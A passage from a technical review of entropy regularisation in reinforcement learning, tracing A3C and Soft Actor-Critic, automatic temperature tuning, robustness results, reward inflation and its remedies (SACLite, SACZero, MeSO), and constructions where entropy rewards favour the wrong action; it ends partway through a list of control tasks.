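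Schäfer and colleagues trace much of the remaining instability to the difference between the task policy and the exploration policy. When A2C learns from another policy's data, it weights each action by its probability under the task policy divided by its probability under the exploration policy. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 give a weight of 50, and reversing them gives 1/50. In DeepSea, swings in these weights appeared to coincide with sudden drops in return, and clipping the weights gave similar results. Penalising differences between the policies reduced both the mismatch and the variation in returns, although that test used only three seeds. The policies drifted further apart when the exploration policy received the bonus alone. Even so, the task policy solved the small DeepSea grid using the exploration policy's data, although the exploration policy itself never earned a high return.

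*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains several exploratory policies, each on its own bonus. It works out how changes in a base policy would affect the task reward that these policies collect, and uses this gradient to update the base policy. Mhammedi and Cohan instead drop the exploration policy, because training one means tracking a bonus that keeps changing. But their search depends on restoring saved states, which is often impractical on a physical robot.

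## How entropy became part of the reward, 2016 to 2021

Several methods in the previous section kept exploration bonuses out of the final policy's reward, but research on entropy moved in the opposite direction. In 2016 a leading algorithm used entropy as a small term in the policy update, and by 2018 SAC had made it part of the reward. Defenders of the change argued that entropy makes training smoother and policies more robust.

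### From a loss term to an objective

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced A3C, which learns a policy and a value estimate from many copies of a task running in parallel. Each policy update follows the direction

∇log π(a|s) × (R − V(s)) + β∇H

where R is the return, V(s) the value estimate and β the weight of the entropy H. The targets for V(s) contain only the task reward, so this is an entropy loss term. Mnih and colleagues set β to 0.01 for Atari games and a driving simulator, and to 0.0001 for continuous control. They reported that the term improved exploration, and credited the idea to a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng.

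Counting entropy as reward has a separate history. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traces the modern version to 2008, when researchers used it to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Many policies can fit the same demonstrations, and maximising entropy gives a principled way to choose among them. By 2017 several groups had brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning, but their off-policy methods needed complicated approximations when actions were continuous. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed SAC to avoid these. It maximises

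J(π) = E Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(·|sₜ)) ]

which is the expected discounted sum of the task reward and α times the entropy. The value estimates then satisfy two equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ]

V(s) is called the soft value of the state. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the soft value is the policy's average Q-value plus α times its entropy in that state. The Q-value includes the entropy of every later choice but not the present one, because the present action is already fixed.

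The best policy under this objective picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). The first section gave the same rule for an entropy loss term, but there the Q-values predicted only the task reward. For example, if a state has two actions that end the episode with rewards of 1 and 0, their Q-values are also 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Probability of the better action | Average Q-value | Entropy payment | Soft value |
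|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.993 | 0.008 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| 5 | 55.0% | 0.550 | 3.441 | 3.991 |

At a temperature of 5, the state is worth almost 4, although neither action earns more than 1. Even at 0.2, entropy can affect where the learner goes. If both actions in another state earned 1, that state would have a soft value of 1.14, and a learner that could reach either state would clearly prefer it. Under the task reward alone, the second state is worth 1 and the first 0.993. Haarnoja and colleagues consider this preference an advantage because it encourages exploration of regions where the policy can act randomly.

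### How well SAC learned

SAC stores and reuses its experience. For each stored step, it samples a next action from the current policy and computes a target from the equations above, using the smaller of two Q-networks' estimates to limit overestimation. The policy is a bell-shaped distribution squeezed into the allowed range of actions. It usually can't match the exponential rule exactly, so each update moves it closer. For a finite set of actions and a fixed temperature, Haarnoja and colleagues proved that alternating full evaluation with full improvement converges to the best policy of the permitted kind. The proof doesn't cover SAC's small steps on neural networks.

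"Soft Actor-Critic" (2018) compared SAC with other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. SAC did about as well as the others on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones. On the hardest, a humanoid with 21 controls, the paper also tested a deterministic variant without entropy, and its results varied far more from seed to seed than SAC's.

This is evidence that SAC's design can stabilise training, but it does not isolate the entropy reward. The variant dropped entropy from the policy update as well as from the value estimates, and it explored with fixed noise instead of learning how random to be. It also performed comparably to SAC on the other five robots. (The next section covers experiments that remove entropy from the value estimates alone.)

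### A temperature that adjusts itself

In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by 5 leaves the best policy unchanged. With an entropy reward, it has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by 5. In the example above, at a temperature of 1, it would raise the probability of the better action from 73 to 99.3 per cent. The first version of SAC controlled randomness this way, with a reward scale of 5 for four of the robots, 10 for the hardest humanoid and 20 for the other humanoid, equivalent to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The policy stayed almost uniform and learned little if the scale was too small, while too large a scale made it learn quickly at first, then become nearly deterministic and stop improving.

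A fixed temperature has the further problem that Q-values usually grow as the policy improves, so the same temperature allows less and less randomness. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, therefore let the designer choose a minimum average entropy, H̄, and have the algorithm find the temperature. After each batch of data, it makes the update

α ← α − λ(H − H̄)

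where H is the policy's present entropy and λ a step size. The temperature rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. Because the target applies to the average over states, the policy can still be precise in one state and random in another.

The default target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, or −6 for the simulated runner HalfCheetah. Each action dimension runs from −1 to 1, and an entropy of −1 per dimension is that of a uniform choice over an interval of width 0.37, a little under a fifth of the range. With this rule, SAC worked well on all six robots without a separate temperature search for each. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern versions usually tune the temperature automatically.

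With automatic tuning, the reward changes in two ways during training. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) writes the reward as r + αH, and α now changes as well as H. Suppose the runner's policy has exactly its target entropy of −6. At a temperature of 0.2, the entropy term lowers the reward by 1.2 per step, which is a discounted total of 120 over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.99. If the temperature halves, that total falls to 60, and the value estimates have to rise by 60 although neither the robot's behaviour nor its task reward has changed. This adds to the moving-target problem. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the convergence theory behind the temperature update assumes a convex problem, which training a neural network is not, but they found that the method worked in practice.

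They also trained physical robots. A small four-legged one learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, and could then climb a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down steps without further training. They attributed this to entropy maximisation, but did not report the same test for a robot trained without it.

### Smoother objectives

Entropy is commonly thought to help because a random policy collects more varied data. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested whether it also helps when no data has to be collected. Their learner starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They computed the policy gradient exactly from the rules of the grid, so it contained no sampling noise. About 25 per cent of random starting policies still ended at the worse reward. None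 did when they added an entropy reward and gradually reduced it to zero.

The failures came from the shape of the objective. For a choice between two actions, the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999, so a nearly certain policy hardly changes even if the other action is better. Ahmed and colleagues took a policy stuck at the worse reward and changed its weights in random directions. None of the changes they tried improved it, but many did when the objective included entropy. The policies between the bad and good solutions were worse than either, and combining entropy with more random behaviour created a smooth path between the two solutions.

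They then trained policies for three simulated robots, fixing the policies' standard deviation, σ, by hand, and tested them with the randomness switched off. For Hopper and Walker, the more random policies learned faster and ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times those of policies trained at σ = 0.1. The best learning rate was ten times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. In Hopper, the curvature of the objective also fluctuated much less during training when the policy was more random, which makes a large constant step size safer.

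HalfCheetah did not show this smoothing, and greater randomness hardly changed the curvature. It sped up learning somewhat, but all the policies reached similar final rewards. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the effect depends strongly on the environment. They used simple linear policies and five seeds in the robot experiments, and they treat the trends as qualitative.

These experiments do not show that an entropy reward works better than an entropy term in the loss. The grid experiment used an entropy reward, but the robot experiments used no entropy bonus of any kind. In the robot experiments, a random policy smoothed the objective, and a loss term can also keep a policy random. The grid result also depended on withdrawing the entropy reward during training, whereas SAC's automatic temperature maintains a minimum level of randomness until training ends.

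### Robustness to changed rewards and dynamics

The robustness argument comes closer to justifying an entropy reward. If a policy can do a task in several ways, some of them may still work after the task changes. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) formalised this intuition in two theorems in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

The first theorem concerns changed rewards. An adversary sees the policy and then alters the rewards within limits. Up to a constant, the maximum-entropy objective equals the return the policy is sure to get under the worst permitted alteration. One of their examples has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the adversary may subtract x from the first reward and y from the second (a negative number raises the reward), provided that

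exp(x) + exp(y) ≤ 2

The adversary can lower the reward of one action by nearly 0.69, but only by greatly raising the reward of the other. A policy that always picks the first action can therefore be sure of only 1.31. The maximum-entropy policy picks it 73 per cent of the time and can be sure of 1.62, because the worst the adversary can do is set both rewards to that value. If nobody alters the rewards, however, the maximum-entropy policy averages 1.73, while always picking the first action earns 2.

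The second theorem concerns changed dynamics, that is, changes in what actions do. It doesn't apply to the reward used in training. To get a guarantee for a reward r, the designer has to train on a more pessimistic one,

(1/T) log r + (entropy of the next state)

where T is the length of the episode and r must be positive. The last term is hard to compute unless the environment is equally random everywhere. Someone who runs SAC on an ordinary reward therefore gets a guarantee about some other reward. The permitted changes are also unusual. In the paper's worked example, the adversary can shift where an action leads only if it also makes the outcome noisier. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the method may not be robust to the kinds of change that other research on robustness considers.

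Their experiments show more practical benefits than the theorems guarantee. A simulated arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. Policies trained with SAC at a temperature of 0.01 often went round it, while those trained at 0.00001 almost always hit it. In a second task the robot inserted a peg, and a search program moved the hole to the worst nearby position. Both kinds of policy almost always succeeded after small moves and failed after large ones, but at 1.5 and 2 cm only the maximum-entropy policy still worked. When the researchers moved the puck mid-episode, only the policy trained at the highest temperature coped with the larger moves. A temperature chosen to meet an entropy target may be too low to give this robustness.

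The test of changed rewards is less informative. On four simulated robots, SAC and a standard method both earned high task reward, but only SAC did well under the worst-case reward. That reward is r − log π, the task reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is almost what SAC maximises in training. The result agrees with the theorem, but it is little evidence of how well SAC would handle the mistakes a designer might make in writing a reward.

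### Combining potential-based shaping with entropy

Designers often shape the reward and add entropy at the same time. The reward for the four-legged robot, for example, combined forward speed with penalties for abrupt movement and for tilting the body. The 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping did not cover entropy rewards. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) proved in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem's guarantee still holds with entropy rewards if the temperature is fixed, the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

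The earlier proof needs only one change. The soft value under the best policy is

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

which takes the place of the maximum over actions. Subtracting the same number from every Q-value in a state lowers this expression by that number, just as it lowers a maximum. Shaping therefore again reduces every Q-value in state s by Φ(s). With a potential of 0.6, the Q-values of 1 and 0 become 0.4 and −0.6, and at a temperature of 1 the policy still picks the better action 73 per cent of the time. As before, a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is equally close to optimal in the original one.

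An entropy reward makes other kinds of shaping riskier, because the best policy then depends on how much better one action is than another, as well as on which is best. In the example, adding 0.5 to the better action raises its probability from 73 to 82 per cent. Without entropy, a small bonus like the 0.1 for each step to the right in the corridor can be harmless, because the best policy stays the same as long as the same action is best. Adamczyk and colleagues use an earlier result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch to show that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if it is potential-based, at least on average. A designer who adds other terms to the reward may therefore have to choose the temperature again.

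The proof assumes a fixed temperature, whereas SAC's automatic version adjusts it during training. Shaping should still not change which policy has the highest return while meeting the entropy target, because it changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount and doesn't change the policy's entropy. But shaping also changes the early value estimates, which affect how random the policy is and therefore the temperature, so training may take a different path. Adamczyk and colleagues tested shaping only in small mazes with known rules, where it sped up the calculation of soft values.

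Potential-based shaping preserves the policy that is best for task reward and entropy together. If entropy has made the wrong behaviour optimal, as in the quadrotor tasks of a later section, shaping can help the learner find that behaviour sooner but can't correct it.

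## Side effects of counting entropy as reward

The tests by Haarnoja and colleagues did not show whether entropy had steadied training through the policy update or through the value estimates. In 2022, Yu and colleagues separated the two by keeping the entropy term in SAC's policy update and changing only what the value estimates counted as reward. Counting entropy as reward helped little or not at all on most of their tasks, and did considerable harm on some.

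### Reward inflation

SAC adds an entropy term to the reward at every step of an episode and adds nothing after the episode ends. If the entropy is positive, the learner loses future bonuses by finishing, so it has an incentive to delay. If the entropy is negative, the term reduces the reward at each step, so the learner has an incentive to finish early. Yu and colleagues call both effects reward inflation.

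Their simplest example is a chain of five places, numbered 0 to 4. The learner starts at place 0, loses 0.05 reward per step, and ends the episode by reaching place 4. At each step it picks a number between −1 and 1. Numbers from 0.8 upwards move it right and all others move it left, so a learner that picks uniformly at random moves right one time in ten. A uniform choice over this range has an entropy of 0.69. At a temperature of 0.2, this adds a bonus of about 0.14 per step. After subtracting the step penalty, the learner gains about 0.09 for each step it delays the end of the episode.

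With γ at 0.99, delaying for ever is therefore worth about 9, while walking straight to the end loses at most 0.2 in task reward. The learner can avoid the end while giving up very little randomness. At place 3, choosing uniformly among the numbers below 0.8 has an entropy of 0.59 and still earns about 0.07 per step after the penalty is subtracted. Episodes stop after 50 steps, but the training program treats this as an interruption, so the value estimates still include bonuses from beyond the limit.

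The opposite happens when actions have a narrow range. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.1 for each step it stays upright and chooses its actions uniformly from an interval of length one half. Its entropy is −0.69, so at a temperature of 0.2 the entropy term subtracts 0.14 per step. This leaves a total of −0.04 per step, which makes falling over immediately better than balancing.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode and offsets the earlier shaping rewards, but an entropy reward has no such correction.

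### SACLite and SACZero

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. SACLite keeps entropy in the policy update and drops it from the value estimates, whose target becomes

r + γQ(s′, a′)

with a′ sampled from the current policy. SAC's own target also contains the entropy bonus −γα log π(a′|s′). SACZero keeps this bonus but subtracts its running average. A typical step then earns nothing extra, while states where the policy is unusually random still earn a bonus and states where it is unusually certain incur a charge.

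All three methods ran on the chain with the same settings and nine seeds each. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, SACLite and SACZero learned the task, but SAC made almost no progress and its value estimates kept rising. With automatic tuning, SAC eventually reached the end every time but needed more experience. Until the temperature falls below about 0.07, a fully random policy gains from delay, so the learner trains on the wrong incentive.

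### The robot that did the splits

The next test used a simulated two-legged robot that earns a total reward of 300 for walking to a distant point. If it falls, it loses 100 and the episode ends. The temperature started at 1 and adjusted automatically. Over 5 million steps, SAC learned more slowly than SACZero and SACLite and reached a lower final score.

Yu and colleagues examined one SAC policy after 2 million steps and found the robot doing the splits on the ground without moving forward. It could not fall from this position, so it could collect the entropy bonus until the time limit of 1,600 steps. The behaviour began soon after 1 million steps. By about 1.2 million, the temperature had dropped enough to remove most of the bonus, but the robot took much longer to stop doing the splits. By then, the low temperature also left the policy little randomness for discovering how to walk.

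On rougher ground, with pits and stairs, SACZero also did worse than SACLite, so subtracting the average bonus did not remove all the harm. Starting at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1 helped SAC on the easier ground and in a spacecraft-landing task, but it hurt SACLite on the rough ground and SACZero in a car-racing task, because these methods needed the early randomness. A low temperature reduces both the unwanted bonus and exploration, whereas SACLite can explore at a high temperature without the bonus.

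SAC, SACZero and SACLite had very similar learning curves on Hopper, Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, four standard locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The only clear difference was that SACZero beat SAC on HalfCheetah. In the first three tasks, an episode ends early if the robot gets into an unhealthy position, so reward inflation must have been present. It probably did little damage because a robot that falls also loses the reward for running, so the task itself favours long episodes. SAC became known for its results on tasks like these, which may explain why the side effect went largely unnoticed.

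### When episodes never end

If episodes never end, an equal bonus c at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Yu and colleagues checked this with a version of the chain in which the learner can stay at place 4 without ending the episode. All three methods reached the best possible result, 47 of 50 steps at place 4, although SAC's value estimates still fluctuated.

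In the robot-arm tasks, an arm had to reach a point, push a box, slide a puck or pick up a box, with a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Episodes ended only at the time limit, so SAC should not have suffered from reward inflation, but it did much worse than SACLite at pushing and picking up the box. Yu and colleagues considered two explanations.

The first side effect is the moving target described in the previous section, since the value estimates have to follow a changing entropy reward. In these tasks γ was 0.98 and the temperature started at 1. If the arm chooses one of its controls uniformly between −1 and 1, the entropy of that control alone adds 0.69/(1 − 0.98), or about 35, to the value of every state. The program rescaled and clipped the task reward to between −1 and 1, so the task reward can add or subtract at most 50. The network first learns the large entropy offset and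 then has to unlearn it, even though the offset does not indicate which action is best.

The second explanation is that SAC changes which actions the agent prefers, favouring those that lead to states where the policy is more random. For instance, an arm may be able to move more randomly when waving in empty space than when gripping a box.

SACZero helps separate the two causes because it removes the average bonus but keeps the differences between states. It did about as well as SACLite at pushing, which suggests that the moving target had caused most of the trouble there. It did clearly worse than SACLite at sliding, which points to changed preferences. SACLite was best at picking up the box, followed by SACZero and then SAC, so both causes seem to have contributed. A starting temperature of 0.1 brought SACZero closer to SACLite but did not fix SAC's poor performance at pushing. The separation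 is imperfect because the differences that SACZero keeps also shrink as the temperature falls, so its targets still move a little.

The same comparison gave different results in eight further control tasks where episodes did not end early. SACLite did much better than SAC on three and about the same on five. SACZero did no better than SAC, so changed preferences were the more likely cause of SAC's weaker results.

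In six safety tasks, a robot had to reach goals while violating a constraint at most once every 2,000 steps on average. The training program adjusted the weight on the constraint automatically, so the value estimates already had to track one moving quantity. SAC learned more slowly than SACLite and SACZero on the goal and button tasks. On the two pushing tasks, it struggled to improve and still broke the limit after 5 million steps. SACZero matched SACLite on average, which suggests that the main problem was a second moving quantity.

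Yu and colleagues ran nine seeds per method, more than many comparisons use. They took most of the settings from earlier work or their own practice with SAC, so the tuning should not have favoured SACLite. They claim that entropy in the policy update supplied most of the practical benefit on the tasks they chose, not that the maximum-entropy objective is unnecessary in general.

### Is the entropy reward needed for robustness?

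Eysenbach and Levine linked maximum-entropy training to robustness against changes in rewards and dynamics. To test whether this robustness requires an entropy reward, Yu and colleagues trained SAC and SACLite to cross an 8 × 8 map between opposite corners, with penalties for entering two regions. They then added an L-shaped obstacle that was absent during training. Over 500 episodes, SAC's average return was 9.46 and SACLite's was 9.68, compared with about 10.3 for the best route without the obstacle.

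They also scored policies with the worst-case reward from Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, r − α log π, at a fixed temperature of 0.1. SACLite did well on this measure too, although its value estimates never included entropy. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that robustness appears only when entropy counts as reward. But the worst-case reward includes a bonus for randomness, and an entropy loss term already encourages randomness. The first test covers only one map and one obstacle. Neither test contradicts the theorem, which concerns the policy that is optimal with the entropy reward.

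Results from a single obstacle may also not generalize to others. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that policy entropy protects against small or uniform disturbances but leaves a policy fragile when something disrupts its usual path. It recommends rewarding variety in the states a policy visits, and reports that this improves performance when obstacles are added. If this is right, neither SAC nor SACLite should cope reliably with a blocked route.

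Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, make a stronger case for the entropy reward. They consider tasks with states that a policy must avoid, such as a cliff in a grid world. In open ground a policy can choose among four directions, so its entropy can be as high as 1.39. Beside the cliff only three directions are safe, so a safe policy's entropy there is at most 1.10. A learner that counts future entropy is therefore rewarded for staying away from the edge even before it risks falling. In their experiments, higher temperatures led to longer routes that stayed farther from the cliff.

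Experiments with SAC on a simulated pendulum and on Hopper showed a similar effect. Policies were trained without added noise, and their most probable actions were then tested under random disturbances. Those trained at higher temperatures avoided failure under stronger noise. But Hopper also moved more slowly, and at high temperatures some policies learned to stand still, which is safe but does not accomplish the task.

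According to Massiani and colleagues, reward inflation can even be useful. If failure ends the episode, the learner loses all later entropy bonuses, which acts as an extra penalty for failing. This requires the entropy to be positive, because if it were negative, failing would spare the learner later penalties. A fixed penalty for failure also has less effect as the temperature rises, so the designer has to raise the penalty along with the temperature.

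These experiments do not include SACLite. An entropy loss term can also keep a learner away from a cliff, because the value estimates then predict the return of a policy that sometimes steps the wrong way. Massiani and colleagues mention a classic example, in which Sarsa with occasional random moves takes a safer path than Q-learning. How much the entropy reward adds to this effect is still unknown.

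### Tests by other researchers

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, reached a conclusion similar to Yu and colleagues' while developing a version of SAC that takes half of each training batch from data gathered earlier by people or other policies. They tested the entropy reward on the hardest task in each of three groups: moving a ball with a simulated hand, guiding a four-legged robot through a large maze, and making a humanoid walk from camera images. Including entropy in the value target made results worse on all three tasks. They recommend starting without it, while keeping entropy in the policy update.

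Broader evidence comes from Atari games, where the learner picks from a small set of actions and SAC had done poorly. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, removed entropy from only the value estimates and kept the automatic temperature. This improved SAC substantially over 20 games with five seeds each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 1, the new version averaged 0.92, after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, compared with 0.78 for deep Q-learning. When they also removed entropy from the policy update, the score fell to roughly that of random play. In this set-up, SAC therefore needed the entropy term in the policy loss but was harmed by counting entropy as reward.

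However, in a smaller test with a fixed temperature tuned for each game, SAC did well with or without the entropy reward. The damage came from combining that reward with a temperature that adjusts itself, which is consistent with the moving-target explanation. A designer who can tune the temperature for every task may not need SACLite.

Asad and colleagues also proved a convergence result for learners that keep a table of values and use different temperatures in the policy update and the value estimates. For a policy temperature τ and a value temperature ζ, the limit on the final error contains a term proportional to

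|τ − ζ| log k / (1 − γ)³

where k is the number of actions. The term vanishes when the temperatures match. With SACLite's choice of ζ = 0, the guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the best entropy-regularised policy, and the neighbourhood can be very large. With 18 actions, τ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the expression is about 29,000, although with the paper's rewards of at most 1 no task return can exceed 100. The theorem shows that the mismatch need not prevent convergence, but at ordinary discount factors it says little about the quality of the result.

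A milder remedy is to recentre the entropy bonus. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) shifts the entropy bonus so that it is zero when the policy is exactly as random as intended, much as SACZero subtracts a running average. In the paper's comparison of several arrangements, using entropy only in the policy update generally performed well and was easier to tune.

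*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that entropy bonuses do not always destabilise training. Its targets add up rewards over many steps before using a value estimate, so each target includes many entropy bonuses. An earlier group had found these bonuses destabilising and kept only the last one. Kleuker and colleagues kept them all, adjusted the temperature automatically, and trained from stored experience. They ran all the methods they compared with randomly chosen settings, for a total of about 27,000 runs. This version had the largest share of successful runs on the seven continuous-control tasks and the highest peak performance. It did not improve on SAC in the seven tasks with discrete actions.

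The result shows that entropy rewards do not by themselves make training unstable, even when each target includes many of them. It does not show that the rewards helped, because every version of SAC in the comparison included them. Testing whether they helped would require a version with the same long targets and no entropy reward.

### Withdrawing the entropy reward gradually

*Universal Stabilization for Maximum Entropy Optimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025; journal issue April 2026) proposes keeping the entropy reward early in training and reducing it to zero by the end. Chen and colleagues are concerned about the noise in SAC's targets as well as the size of the bonus. SAC estimates the policy's entropy at the next state by sampling one action and using its −log π, which can be very large if the action was improbable. For a policy that picks one of two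 actions 99 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.056, but the sampled value is 0.01 on most steps and 4.6 on one step in a hundred. Chen and colleagues argue that such jumps cause sharp spikes in the Q-function, which make the policy's actions jittery.

This argument omits the Q-value of the sampled action, which is also part of the target and is usually low for improbable actions. If the policy follows SAC's exponential rule exactly, the lower Q-value cancels the larger entropy term. In the previous section's example, with Q-values of 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the better action contributes 1 + 0.313 and the worse one 0 + 1.313, so the total is 1.313 whichever action SAC samples. Without the entropy term, the total would vary between 1 and 0. Spikes can therefore arise only to the extent that the policy departs from the rule, as it often does while a network is still learning. Chen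 and colleagues' evidence is indirect, because they plot Q-values over training and differences between consecutive actions, which do not measure how much noise the entropy term adds to the targets.

Their method, MeSO, changes SAC in two places. The first change is to the policy update. SAC moves the policy towards the distribution given by the exponential rule, using a measure of mismatch that averages over the actions the policy itself takes. MeSO adds β times a second measure, which averages over the actions the exponential rule favours. This penalises the policy for neglecting any good action, and Chen and colleagues intend it to limit abrupt changes. The second change gives the value estimates their own temperature,

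α′ = (1 − t/T) × α × w

where t is the current training step, T the total number of steps and w a starting weight that the designer sets for each task. At the start with w = 1, the value estimates count entropy as SAC does. By the end they ignore it, as SACLite does throughout.

Chen and colleagues tested MeSO on six MuJoCo robots, with six seeds and a million steps each. On Humanoid, the most complex, it reached a reward of 5,000 after about 400,000 steps, roughly twice as fast as SAC. It also beat SAC on HalfCheetah, though DSAC-v2, a recent variant of SAC, did better still, and on several of the other robots its advantage was slight. MeSO's consecutive actions generally differed less than SAC's. In a harder task, where a humanoid has to chase a flag while cubes hit it, SAC's performance deteriorated during training while MeSO's stayed stable. Chen and colleagues attribute SAC's decline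 to value estimates in which the entropy term far outweighed the task reward.

They disagree with Yu and colleagues about what to do early in training. When they varied only α′, more entropy in the value targets clearly helped on Humanoid, but too much made policies unstable on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They conclude that complex tasks need a large entropy reward at first and a smaller one later, whereas SACLite would remove it from the beginning.

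The two sets of results are compatible, since Yu and colleagues did not test Humanoid and found little difference between the methods on the simpler MuJoCo robots. Chen and colleagues did not include SACLite among their baselines, so MeSO's advantage over SAC might come from the new policy update, the falling entropy reward, or choosing w separately for each task. Withdrawing the entropy reward during training also shifts every value estimate. MeSO spreads this shift over the whole run, which may be less disruptive than the rapid early fall in SAC's temperature, but the estimates still have to adjust to a changing target.

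## Control tasks in which entropy favours the wrong action

Most of the failures in the previous section arose because SAC prolonged episodes to gain entropy or because its value targets kept moving. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a failure with neither cause. Every episode in its example has the same length, the temperature is fixed, and the learner can train indefinitely. The learner still converges to the wrong action because that action is better once entropy counts as reward.

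### A reward that requires precision

The learner picks two numbers in turn, each between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The best policy is to pick a negative number and then one within 0.1 of zero, which earns 1 every time.

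With continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum in the earlier formula for a state's soft value under the best policy:

V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)/α) da

At a temperature of 1, the actions that earn −20 contribute almost nothing to this integral. In the good state that leaves a range of width 0.2, while in the bad state the whole range of width 2 counts:

V(good) = 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61

V(bad) = −1 + ln 2 = −0.31

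Aiming at a tenth of the range gains 2 in reward but loses ln 10, or about 2.30, in entropy, so the entropy-regularised objective favours the bad state. More training can't correct this misdirection because it comes from the objective itself.

If we ignore discounting, the good state has the higher value only at temperatures below 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. Zhang and colleagues show that for any positive temperature, the bad state can be given a reward that recreates the problem. But a low temperature limits how much reward the learner can lose. At 0.2, the bad state's reward would have to exceed 0.54 to make its value higher, so the learner could lose at most 0.46 by choosing it.

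The loss can be larger when a task demands more precision. If each of a quadrotor's four controls has to stay within a tenth of its range, the policy's entropy is 9.2 below that of a uniform policy. At a temperature of 0.2, the loss is 1.84 per step for as long as the precision is necessary. With continuous actions this difference has no upper limit, because entropy can keep falling without bound as the policy becomes more precise.

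In the toy problem, the ideal soft policy picks the bad half of the range only about 57 per cent of the time. SAC did worse because its policy has a single peak, which training placed at the centre of the bad half. The policy's shape also lowered the value of the good state. A bell curve has to be narrower than the target range to avoid the penalty of −20, and the one SAC learned had an entropy of about −2.2, compared with −1.61 for a uniform choice over that range. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the good half was then worth −1.70 and the bad half −0.49. The means and spreads they report give about −1.20 and −0.31 instead, but the gap widens either way. SAC's failure therefore came partly from the entropy reward and partly from the limited shape of its policy.

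PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good half. Including entropy only in the policy update, as SACLite does, would also have helped, because the two halves would then be worth about 1 and −1. With those values, the exponential rule would pick the good half 88 per cent of the time even at a temperature of 1.

### Adding a trap to any task

Zhang and colleagues extend the example to other tasks with continuous actions. They choose a state and insert an extra state before each of its possible successors. From the inserted state, some actions lead to the original successor and the rest lead to a dead end. The sizes of these two groups of actions and the reward at the dead end determine the inserted state's soft value.

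This gives enough control to dictate the policy. Under SAC's exponential rule, a policy π is optimal in state s if

Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s)

One can therefore start with any policy, however bad, work out the Q-values that would make it optimal, and adjust the inserted states until they produce those values.

For example, take the two actions from an earlier section, which earned 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the best soft policy picked the better action 73 per cent of the time. Suppose the learner must also steer through a passage after either action, with a huge penalty for missing it. The passage has a width of 1 after the worse action and 0.135 after the better one. Adding the logarithms of these widths, 0 and −2, to the rewards gives soft values of 0 for the worse action and −1 for the better one. The policy now picks the worse action 73 per cent of the time. A learner that ignores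 entropy still does best by choosing the better action and aiming carefully.

By the theorem, such additions can make any chosen policy entropy-optimal in the selected state without affecting the policy in the other original states. If the inserted states also give a reward that offsets the extra step's discounting, the true optimal policy stays the same. Applied to every state, the construction can turn the worst policy of the original task into the best one for a maximum-entropy learner. However, an inserted state can't separate two actions that lead to the same state.

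An existence proof like this suggests looking for a state in which only precise actions succeed, next to states where the policy can act randomly but from which it cannot recover. It does not show how many ordinary tasks contain such traps, or how much reward a learner loses because of them. The construction is tailored to a known temperature, so a designer may be able to avoid the trap by lowering the temperature.

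### Six control tasks

To look for this pattern in more realistic settings, Zhang and colleagues trained SAC at a fixed temperature of 0.2 and PPO without an entropy bonus on six simulated tasks, with five seeds each. SAC did worse on three of them:

- A wheeled vehicle had to follow a curved path at high speed, with a physical model that included slipping tyres.
- A quadrotor had to follow a path by setting the speed of each rotor separately.
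- A small four-legged robot had to walk by controlling eight joints.

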